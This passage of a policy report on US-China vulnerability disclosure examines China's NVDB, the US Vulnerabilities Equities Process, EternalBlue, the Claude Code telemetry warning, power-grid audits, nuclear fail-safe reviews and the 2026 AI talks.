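None of this evidence shows that a particular report from the NVDB was used in an attack. Outsiders can see little of the NVDB, which opens for only 12 hours a day and requires users to be Chinese citizens with a local phone number. Sharing reports early can also help defenders, because security companies can learn to detect an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso think this could give China a real advantage over the American system, but they could not confirm that the companies see all the reports.

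A foreign government would have reason not to report flaws to a Chinese database even without proof of a past attack, because it knows that intelligence officers can get the reports and would expect them to exploit the flaws.

### Log4j and Alibaba

Log4j is a free software component that many programs use to record events. In 2021 it had a feature that could fetch and run code from an internet address. An attacker could take over a server just by getting it to record text containing such an address, for example by entering the text as a user name.

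In late November 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba found the flaw and privately told the Apache Software Foundation, the volunteer organisation that maintains Log4j. A month later the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for sharing threat information for six months, apparently because the company had not reported the flaw to the ministry directly and promptly.

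The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) concludes that the ministry punished Alibaba for following best practice, or close to it. The ministry may have had other motives, because Alibaba was already in trouble with the authorities and had recently paid huge antitrust fines. But the case still showed other Chinese researchers that they could be punished for doing the same. Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so the case also suggests that the duty covers flaws a company finds in other people's software.

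Apache released a patch about two weeks after the report. If Alibaba had told the ministry within 48 hours, officials would have known for most of those two weeks how to break into a large share of the world's servers. They might have used the time only to protect Chinese networks, but nobody outside the government could have checked.

### How the United States decides what to keep

When an American agency finds a flaw that the product's maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret. Telling the maker makes everyone safer, including the people the agency wants to spy on. Agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which an "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out the steps.

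The agency that finds the flaw notifies a secretariat at the NSA and recommends either telling the maker or restricting the information to the government. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If any object, experts have seven business days to seek a compromise. The Equities Review Board makes the decision, by vote if it cannot reach consensus. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury. An agency that disputes the decision can appeal to the National Security Council, and nobody tells the maker until the council has settled the dispute.

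The board weighs four kinds of interest:

- **Defence:** how many people use the product, how much harm an attack would do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how many users would install a patch.
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations:** how useful the flaw is against important targets, and whether there is another way to get the same result.
- **Commerce:** what would happen to relations with industry if companies learned that the government had known.
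- **International partnerships:** what would happen to relations with other countries.

The charter does not specify how to weigh these against each other, but it states that disclosure is in the national interest in "the vast majority of cases". It also requires the board to reconsider, once a year, each flaw it keeps secret. The board can choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

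Some flaws never go before the full board. Agreements with foreign or private partners can bar disclosure, and flaws involved in sensitive operations can also be exempt. The detailed categories of exemption are classified. Agencies report these flaws directly to the board's chair, and the other members learn only how many there are.

The public learns very little. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies, published its first unclassified figures in the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. The board had reviewed ten of them in earlier years, which suggests that the yearly review sometimes leads to disclosure. The office did not know how many of the 39 had a patch, because the agencies don't collect that information. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed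 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that Congress also receives, in secret, the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review.

Outsiders cannot tell what share of flaws the agencies disclosed without knowing how many they submitted. The 39 disclosures would be about 91 percent of 43 submissions, the share the NSA claimed to disclose under President Obama, but only 10 percent of 390. Even 91 percent could mislead, because the flaws withheld would presumably be the most useful ones. According to DevX, Reuters also reported, citing official sources, that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them.

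China's rule requires much more of private companies than the American process, which covers only vulnerabilities the government itself learns about. But neither government lets rivals see the vulnerabilities it has kept.

### The cost of keeping EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a machine without its user doing anything. Former officials said the agency had used it for more than five years.

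The NSA then lost control of EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the agency warned it, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online. In May someone built it into WannaCry, a program that spread by itself, encrypted people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June an even more destructive program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

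When WannaCry struck, its victims had not installed a patch that had been available for two months, and some would not have installed an earlier one either. But a patch released in 2012 would have reached far more of the world's computers by 2017, and every new copy of Windows would have included the fix. The NSA presumably gained valuable intelligence from the tool in those years, but this mainly benefited the United States, while much of the damage fell on countries that had no say in the decision.

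The government published its charter six months after WannaCry. Among its criteria is how likely hostile actors are to "discover or acquire knowledge" of a flaw, and "acquire" covers theft. The risk grows with time. If the chance that someone else finds or steals a flaw is *r* each year, the chance that it happens within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

At 10 percent a year, the chance over five years is 41 percent. A board that reviews the flaw each year and considers only the next 12 months will see a 10 percent risk every time, and may decide five times in a row to keep it.

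### The warning about Claude Code

On 8 July 2026 the NVDB warned Chinese users of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and checking software. The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) gives the affected versions as 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. The NVDB said these versions could send a user's location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without consent, and told users to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the code.

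Engineers at Alibaba had found the code by taking the program apart, according to *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* (McCann, 2026). The code checked whether a computer was set to a Chinese time zone, used a proxy server (which hides where a connection comes from) or appeared to belong to an AI laboratory.

Thariq Shihipar, a Claude Code engineer, had already confirmed that the feature existed. In a post quoted by Pakistan Today's *China warns of backdoor in Anthropic Claude Code* (2026), he called it an experiment started in March to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation (training one model on another's answers). He wrote that Anthropic had since introduced stronger measures and would remove the code in the next day's release. Anthropic blocks customers in China, but people there still reach its products through proxies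 and resellers, so it had a plausible reason to look for them. It had also publicly accused Alibaba of large-scale distillation in June.

The warning was mostly sound as a technical notice. It named exact versions, described what they did and offered a remedy that worked. The maker had admitted the central fact, and anyone with an old copy could repeat Alibaba's analysis. "Backdoor" was a loaded word, because it usually means a hidden way into a system, whereas this code sent information out. But users could fairly complain that nobody had told them about the code.

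The warning was also useful to Beijing because it advised Chinese companies to remove an American competitor's product while that competitor was in a dispute with a leading Chinese company. When Cary and Del Rosso studied the NVDB in 2023, it did not publish the flaws it received, so officials decide which ones become public warnings. A warning can be accurate even if the decision to issue it is political. An outsider judging that decision would want to know whether the NVDB also warns users about Chinese programs that secretly report on them.

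Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that the NVDB's warning led Alibaba to ban the tool. But CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that Alibaba told employees about the ban, which took effect on 10 July, the week before the warning, so the company acted before the government did. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the episode and American restrictions on Chinese robots and power inverters as examples of spreading distrust.

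A shared registry would need a rule for this kind of case. The rule could separate the description of a flaw, which both sides can test, from national warnings about it. The entry for Claude Code could then have listed the versions and the data they sent, without the word "backdoor", and each government could have added its own advice.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Two American companies have voluntarily done much of what the Chinese rule requires. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

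Coordinated disclosure usually starts with telling the maker, but that is hard to apply here. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect everyone who relies on it, and no single company can issue a patch. The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is based on different mathematics and designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027.

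The US government issued its own warnings on 2 December. In one, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In another, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true if an attack is too difficult for criminals but not for a state. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies also called for a faster switch.

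A foreign government will notice that the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. The companies found the weaknesses "in recent months", so the agency may have known about them for weeks or longer before the public warning. Outsiders can't tell how long without the dates. Under the 2017 charter, the NSA takes responsibility for a flaw in any cryptography it has approved and submits the flaw for review, but the companies didn't say in their statement whether that happened.

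Telling the government first was still reasonable, because publishing the methods would have helped every attacker at once and saying nothing would have left defenders with no reason to hurry. To reassure other countries, the companies could publish a hash of each report they gave the government, as Anthropic already does for software flaws.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, wrote about the affair the day before the companies' statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports disclosing dangerous discoveries carefully, especially when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also doubts that anyone can keep a mathematical discovery inside one country or a few AI laboratories.

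(Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which her article discloses.)

Her argument also implies that secrecy is useful only for a limited time. If Chinese researchers can find the same weaknesses with their own models, withholding the methods does little more than delay them, and the delay helps only if people use it to replace the old cryptography. A government that postponed its warning so that it could read more foreign messages would also leave its own citizens' messages exposed to anyone who found the weaknesses independently.

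### Why each state would read and withhold

Suppose that two states each know a secret flaw in software they both use. Repairing a flaw is worth 3 to each state, in arbitrary units, and keeping one as a weapon is worth 4 to the state that knows it. Compared with a world in which both stay silent, the first state gets:

| | The other state reports its flaw | The other state withholds its flaw |
|---|---|---|
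| First state reports | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| First state withholds | 3 | 0 |

Each state does better by withholding, whatever the other does. Both therefore withhold and get 0, although both would get 2 if they reported. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Repeated dealings can help, because a state that expects to need the other's reports next year has a reason to contribute this year. But that works only if each state can tell when the other is cheating, and a registry doesn't show which flaws a state has withheld.

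If members can read reports before a patch exists, each can also exploit the flaws the other reports until they are patched, which makes reporting even less attractive.

If a secret flaw were worth only 2 as a weapon, reporting it would be the better choice regardless of what the other state did. AI may lower the value of secret flaws by making it more likely that someone else finds them. If models raise the yearly chance of this from 10 percent to 50 percent, a flaw has only a 3 percent chance of staying secret for five years. A state with much better models than its rivals might still prefer to keep flaws secret, because it could expect to find some that nobody else would.

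### Possible remedies

A registry could send every report to all its members at the same time, so that the host country would get no head start. This would be fairer than a registry run by one government, but it would reveal unpatched flaws to every member's hackers, and members with more hackers would benefit more.

A neutral custodian could hold the reports until makers had fixed the flaws, perhaps encrypting them and dividing the key among offices in several countries so that no single government could open the archive. But makers have to read the reports to fix the flaws, and the custodian can't control what happens to their copies. A maker that does business in China must then tell the industry ministry within 48 hours, and an American maker might consult Washington, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Discussing a possible American database, Cary and Del Rosso also warn that a central store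 of flaws and intrusions would attract foreign spies.

The safest arrangement is to share only flaws that already have a patch. Members would reveal little that attackers couldn't learn from the patch, and they could still check each other's repairs. Cary and Del Rosso favour something similar within the United States. They want the organisations that issue CVE numbers to work faster, perhaps prompted by a public ranking of their average times.

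However, the registry would miss the flaws that matter most to arms control. Waiting for patches made little difference in 2018 and 2019, when they arrived an average of nine days after a report, according to figures Cary and Del Rosso cite. AI now finds flaws faster than people repair them, so most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects would still be missing from the registry. The cryptographic weaknesses would have stayed off it until the world had changed its cryptography, which could take years.

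For those cases, states could share the remedy and keep the flaw secret. The American charter allows this, and the December warnings publicly recommended which cryptography to adopt without explaining how to break the old kind. A voluntary UN norm encourages states to report flaws responsibly, and Xiao wants Beijing and Washington to discuss a channel for notifying each other of AI vulnerabilities. States could send a short message recommending a particular repair through such a channel much more easily than a working attack.

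The recipient would have to trust the recommended repair, and China has reason to be careful. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after evidence emerged that the NSA could have built a backdoor into it. But the post-quantum standards are public, so Chinese mathematicians can try to break them before Chinese banks adopt them.

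## Security audits of power grids and nuclear command systems

A power company can learn from a registry which flaws to repair, but only someone with access to the company's systems can check that it has repaired them. In North America, auditors do this for the power grid under compulsory standards. Nuclear command systems get much less outside scrutiny. The United States has twice had independent panels review its systems, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, wants every other nuclear state to do the same.

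### The rules for the grid

Power companies share electricity when demand is high, so one company's poor security can endanger its neighbours. For years an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), relied on voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of American security rules, describes how NERC asked for legal powers. Congress granted them in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. NERC now writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and enforces them.

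Twelve of the standards concern security. FERC estimates that 1,492 American organisations spend 833,369 hours and $64.4 million a year on the paperwork, according to PolicyRisk's summary of a federal notice. That is an average of about 560 hours and $43,000 each.

Companies sort their control systems into high, medium and low impact, according to how much damage a failure would do. FERC (2026) noted in a rule published in March that most are low impact and therefore face fewer requirements. An attacker could still cause serious trouble by hitting many low-impact systems at once, so the rule adds some baseline protections.

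NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires companies to check for new security patches at least every 35 days, but only for high- and medium-impact systems. Within 35 days of each check, a company must install the applicable patches, or write or update a dated plan for dealing with the flaws. If it needs more time to carry out the plan, one of its own senior managers can approve an extension.

### How the auditors work

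Six regional bodies do most of the power grid auditing. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six, lists four methods in *More about Compliance Monitoring*: audits, spot checks, investigations and self-certifications. NERC audits the regional bodies, and FERC leads some security audits itself. Power companies used to expect an audit every three or six years, depending on their role in the grid. McMillan explains in *Evolution of Regulatory Oversight* that the regional bodies now decide what to examine according to risk.

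A template letter from MRO, another of the regional bodies, sets out the schedule. Four weeks after receiving it, the company sends lists from which the auditors can draw samples. The company then has until the day before the document review to supply the evidence, which for patches might be an export from a software tool that records when each one was installed.

Sampling is a good way to find widespread carelessness but a poor way to find a single intruder. Suppose a company lists 1,000 devices and the auditors examine 50 at random. If 100 of the devices lack a patch, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about

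(1 − 0.1)^50 ≈ 0.005, or half a percent

If an intruder controls only one device, the chance that it is in the sample is 5 percent, or zero if the company left the device off its list.

ReliabilityFirst's *How to Excel at a CIP Audit* (2023) tells companies that the audit team is seeking "reasonable assurance" of compliance, which is less than certainty.

### Penalties

In 2019 NERC proposed a $356,000 penalty for a company that had broken rules on the physical security of its computer equipment for 13 months. Crowell & Moring's *Delayed Self-Report and Poor Internal Controls Lead to Greater Penalties* (2019) reports that the company disclosed the violations itself, but so late that it got no credit. NERC judged that the violations had posed a serious risk to the grid. The penalty was about $900 per day of violation, which may be less than the security would have cost.

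NERC did not name the company. This is sensible, because attackers would otherwise know where to look, but it also means outsiders can't use the penalties to judge how secure a particular company is.

A later case shows how much auditors depend on the power to demand information. In October 2025 the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power agreed to pay $350,000 and accept monitoring. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* (2025) states that the investigation concerned rules on giving access to data and submitting information. FERC can penalise an American utility that withholds its records, but an international inspector could do little except complain if a major power did the same.

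### Seventy days to install a patch

A company can leave a flaw open for 70 days without breaking the rule, because a patch released just after one check can wait 35 days for the next check and another 35 days for installation. The flaw can stay open longer if the company writes a plan instead of installing the patch.

This 70-day interval was less risky before models such as Claude Mythos Preview could turn newly published flaws into attacks. If an attacker's model needs two days to build an attack from a patch, a company that takes the full 70 days will be exposed for the remaining 68.

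The comparison makes the grid look somewhat more vulnerable than it is. Operators usually separate their control systems from the internet, so an attacker needs a way in before they can exploit the flaw. Operators also have good reason to test patches before installing them, since a faulty one could shut down the equipment it was meant to protect. But a long delay is hard to justify for a serious flaw in a system that outsiders can reach.

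The rule treats such a flaw the same as a trivial one. A commentary on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, calls compliance "hugely expensive" for the security it provides, because companies must deal with every applicable patch on the same timetable, even if the flaw it fixes poses no risk to them. Requiring repairs within days for flaws that attackers could easily exploit, and allowing months for the rest, would probably give more protection for the same money.

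Another gap is that the rule covers only flaws that have a patch, as ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) points out. A company could pass its audit on patching while running software with many known flaws that its makers had not yet fixed.

### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared the grid's rules with those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, hospitals, payment cards and government contractors. Their clearest finding is that organisations cannot be relied on to certify their own security. The Pentagon at first let contractors confirm their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required protections in place. Some lacked even multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The health department found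 similar problems when it began auditing medical organisations that had previously assessed themselves.

Auditing can also be understaffed. The health department's privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, but at one point it had only 60 investigators, or roughly one for every 17,000.

Auditors can also have poor tools. In the payment card industry, some of the scanners used to certify companies did not consistently detect known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. A detailed standard can also lead companies to focus on meeting each listed requirement instead of thinking about how someone might attack them.

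Mitch and colleagues could not determine which set of rules produces the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the organisations are. Their evidence that audits make organisations follow the rules is stronger than their evidence that following the rules keeps attackers out.

One strict proposal for developers of high-risk AI models would combine audits and in-person inspections with simulated attacks by government teams, with the aim of making security strong enough to withstand attacks by another state. An agreement that limited who could have a dangerous model would need something like this, because a state could otherwise get around the limit by stealing the model's weights.

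### The fail-safe review

"Fail-safe" began as an engineering term. By 1958 the US Air Force was using it for a plan under which bombers would continue to their targets only if ordered to. In nuclear policy it now covers any safeguard against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon, such as coded locks or the rule that no single person may be able to launch a weapon.

A fail-safe review examines whether these safeguards still work. The first American one ran from 1990 to 1992. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick to lead an independent committee. It called for more than 50 steps, according to *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024). Little of this is public, but *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a European Leadership Network paper, traces at least one change to the review. In the late 1990s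 the US Navy fitted coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines.

By 2020 the command system faced hackers as well as human error. In March that year Sam Nunn, NTI's co-founder and a former senator who had pressed for the first review, proposed that all nuclear states carry out reviews. Congress ordered a new American review in December 2021. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* describes this review as covering the weapons, the command and communication systems, and the systems that warn of an attack. False warnings were one of the review's main concerns.

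The second review finished in 2024. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that Congress was briefed on it, whereas Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not been. NTI is more likely to know, because it worked with Congress to get the review. Berghofer adds that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the findings or how it would respond to them.

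No other nuclear state is known to have held a similar review. In Britain, Lord Browne asked the government in 2023 whether it would hold one. Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) records that the defence minister, Baroness Goldie, expressed "absolute confidence" in the British deterrent and declined to discuss in detail how the government checked it. She said that regulators inside and outside the defence ministry monitor it. France sets out its nuclear safeguards in its published defence code and reports on them to parliament. It updated the safeguards in 2024 to deal with new threats to information systems. French officials avoid the term "fail-safe" because they regard their arrangements as specific to France.

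NTI has held workshops with officials and experts from Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan, and took its campaign to Beijing in 2025. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, which lists its activities into 2026, mentions no completed review outside the United States. The term "fail-safe" is an obstacle because it doesn't translate easily into Chinese or Russian. Berghofer suggests that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty start by writing a glossary.

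### Making an attack less rewarding

The simplest use of an audit in arms control requires no contact with the rival. Suppose that a successful attack on a power grid would be worth 100 to an attacker, in arbitrary units, and would cost 10 to prepare. If the attack has an even chance of success, its expected value is

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

If audits and repairs cut the chance of success to 5 percent, the value falls to −5 and the attack is no longer worth preparing. The defender doesn't have to convince the attacker that security has improved, because the attacker will discover this when it tries to get in.

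AI may undo some of this. A model that lowers the cost of preparation from 10 to 1 would make even the 5 percent chance worth taking, with an expected value of 4. The defender would then have to keep improving its security to stay where it was.

Nuclear command systems are a special case because a rival also benefits when they are secure against mistakes. Russia is safer if an American computer error can't launch a missile at Moscow. But the 1990 committee also had to consider whether American forces would launch promptly and reliably when ordered to. A Russian planner might welcome safeguards against accidental launch but see improvements in launch speed and reliability as making American weapons more effective. A government that wanted its review to reassure others could report the two kinds of improvement separately.

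### Telling others that the review happened

A state could announce that it had reviewed its systems and invite others to do the same. Andreasen points out that such reviews need no treaty or verification, so a government can start without waiting for its rivals.

Governments have already made related promises about AI. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France agreed to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches, according to War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch a nuclear weapon, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Announcing a completed review would add to these promises a statement that someone had checked the systems.

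But outsiders could not tell whether the review was thorough. American defence contractors overstated their security to their own government, and a state reporting to an enemy has a stronger motive to do so. The state could make its announcement more believable by naming the reviewers, describing what they examined, briefing its legislature and stating how many recommendations it had carried out. It could also publish a hash of the secret report to prove later that nobody had changed it, although the hash would not show whether the report was any good.

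Berghofer wanted Britain and France to describe their safeguards at the treaty's 2026 review conference. That conference ended without an agreed document, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February. Still, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may have better prospects than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. Announcements about fail-safe reviews are among the easier steps to try, because a government gives up no weapons and can keep its findings secret.

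### Why foreign inspectors would get a target list

A rival that distrusted these announcements might ask to send its own inspectors, who would need much the same evidence as a domestic auditor. CIP-007-6 gives examples of that evidence for the grid.

| Evidence that a power company might show auditors | What an attacker could learn from it |
|---|---|
| A list of open network ports on each device | Where to connect |
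| A dated plan for a patch that it has not installed | Which flaw is still open, and for how long |
| Firewall settings | Which connections get through |
| Settings for security alerts | Which actions will set off an alarm |

Inspectors would learn all of this from an honest inspection, without stealing anything. The company could repair the listed flaws after they left, but changing the layout of the network would be much harder.

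Inspecting nuclear command systems could itself make war more likely. Inspectors who learned how launch orders travel would also learn how to block them. Their government might then believe that it could strike first and prevent retaliation. The inspected state would know this, and might put its forces on higher alert or authorize more officers to launch. Either would increase the risk of a mistaken launch, which the inspection was supposed to reduce.

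Limited visits would be safer. A state could show foreigners how it trains its auditors, or let them watch a drill on equipment built for the purpose. The visitors would learn something about the quality of its methods, but nothing about whether its real systems were sound. A neutral auditor could see more and report only whether the systems passed. However, a neutral body that kept records on several countries' grids would be an obvious target for spies, and no nuclear state is likely to let one inspect its command system.

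### The UN norms and Volt Typhoon

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, set out 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. Under the norms, a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure, or impair its operation, in breach of international law. States should also protect their own infrastructure, encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly, and share the remedies.

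The group appointed no inspectors, and the norms are open to broad interpretation. China can present its 48-hour reporting rule as responsible reporting, and the United States can do the same with its agencies' process for deciding which flaws to disclose.

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers who broke into American infrastructure. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group worked for the Chinese state, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or war, because its activity was of little use for ordinary spying. China denies responsibility.

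The intrusions may not have broken the norm on damage, even if the American account is right, because the hackers had gained the ability to cause harm but, so far as the public knows, had not used it. A state could therefore keep access to a rival's power companies for years and still claim to respect the norm. A stricter rule would ban states from entering such networks at all, but both countries' intelligence services would probably want an exception for spying, and the victim often can't tell spying from preparation for an attack.

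Volt Typhoon was also hard for an ordinary audit to find. The hackers mostly used stolen accounts and the administrative tools already on the victims' machines, so there was little malicious software to detect. The grid standard requires companies to record successful logins, but a login with a stolen password looks like any other. Only the more important sites have to keep their logs, and only for 90 days where feasible. An auditor who found an intruder who had been inside for five years might have no record of how or when the break-in happened.

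A clean audit would be weak evidence that a network was free of intruders. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a rival is inside a company's network, and that an audit would find the intruder 40 percent of the time. After an audit finds nothing, the chance that the intruder is there is still

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

If better auditors found 90 percent of intruders, a clean result would lower the chance that an intruder was present to about 9 percent.

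Even perfect auditors could vouch only for the networks they examined, on the day they examined them. If China promised to stop its intrusions and American companies then found no more intruders, China might have kept its word, or its hackers might have become harder to detect or kept trying and failed. If auditors found an intruder, they would still have to prove who was responsible, which Hugging Face couldn't do in July 2026.

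### What an audit of AI would add

Auditors under the grid standard look at patches, open ports, malicious software and logs, but they could examine all of these without learning where a company uses AI. For example, a program that sorts alarms for a control-room operator might contain an AI model or send its data to one on the supplier's computers. The program's name and version number in a patch record might not show that it uses AI.

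Nuclear states may have the same difficulty. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), an article by its senior director Isabelle Williams, warns that AI is entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support while governments debate who may order a launch. A president could keep sole authority and still base the decision on a warning that an AI model had misread. NTI (2025) had already warned that keeping a "human in the loop" might not be enough. Williams wants a new generation of fail-safe reviews that accounts for AI. In her view, earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but both assumptions may no longer hold.

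An audit would start with an inventory of the AI models in the system. For each model, the auditors would record who supplied it, the hash of its weights, what data it receives, who can update it, whether it can act by itself or only advise, and what the staff do when it fails. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors of drones trace every command that can reach the weapon. This method could be adapted to the switches that cut power to a city. An auditor would trace the commands back from each switch and note every model that could send or alter one.

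Domestic auditors could search for models that a company had forgotten to list. A foreign government would see only what the state chose to declare, such as a promise that no AI processes data from its warning sensors before officers read it. That promise would be more specific than one of human control, and a whistleblower could more easily show it was false.

The auditors would next attack the systems with current AI models. Nobody should try this on a working grid, so they would build a copy of part of the network, as the Huawei laboratory in Banbury did for telephone operators. They would give a model an ordinary employee's account and see whether it could reach the controls. Each attempt might cost less than $100, judging by the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks, though the copy would cost far more. The auditors would have to repeat the exercise whenever a much stronger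 model appeared, because it might break into a network that had withstood the models available a few months earlier.

Auditors could run an open-weight model on their own computers, so the network's plans would not go to an AI company and no provider's safeguards could stop the test halfway. But they would also want to try the strongest closed models. The American executive order of June 2026 offers some infrastructure partners early access, which could make such tests possible, but it doesn't require anyone to carry them out.

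An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch and judge the whole command system, including any AI, against it, as regulators do for civil reactor safety. This standard would be more demanding than checking whether a human is involved, since a tired or misinformed human can also make a mistake.

Showing that a system met the standard would be very hard. The United States tests its land-based missiles with simulated launches twice a year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, and keeps the performance data secret. If each exercise counted as one trial, collecting 300 successes would take 150 years and would show only that the failure rate was probably below 1 percent. The exercises also test whether missiles respond to an order, not whether they might launch without one. Reactor engineers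 estimate the likelihood of rare accidents by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which they know from decades of use. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI model that its supplier replaces every few months.

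## Negotiating checks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met several times in 2026 to discuss AI. By early December their governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit anything, or to let each other's experts look at a model, a data centre or a power grid.

### The talks of 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, by Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the summit had brought AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, by the American think tank CFR, gave a less hopeful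 assessment. The Board of Trade that came out of the summit covered "non-sensitive goods" and appeared to leave AI, advanced chips, export controls and critical infrastructure out of the bargaining.

Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the first AI talks under the Trump administration were expected that month. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The proposal left out chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China Daily's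 *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirmed that the two teams had discussed AI.

Xi then came to Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote on 25 September in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Within a day, both governments had published statements announcing a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", its preferred name for AI. The two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

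Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the agreed dialogue and channel have no means of verification or enforcement and restrain neither country's AI. She regards them as confidence-building measures, not arms control.

In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week after the summit he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

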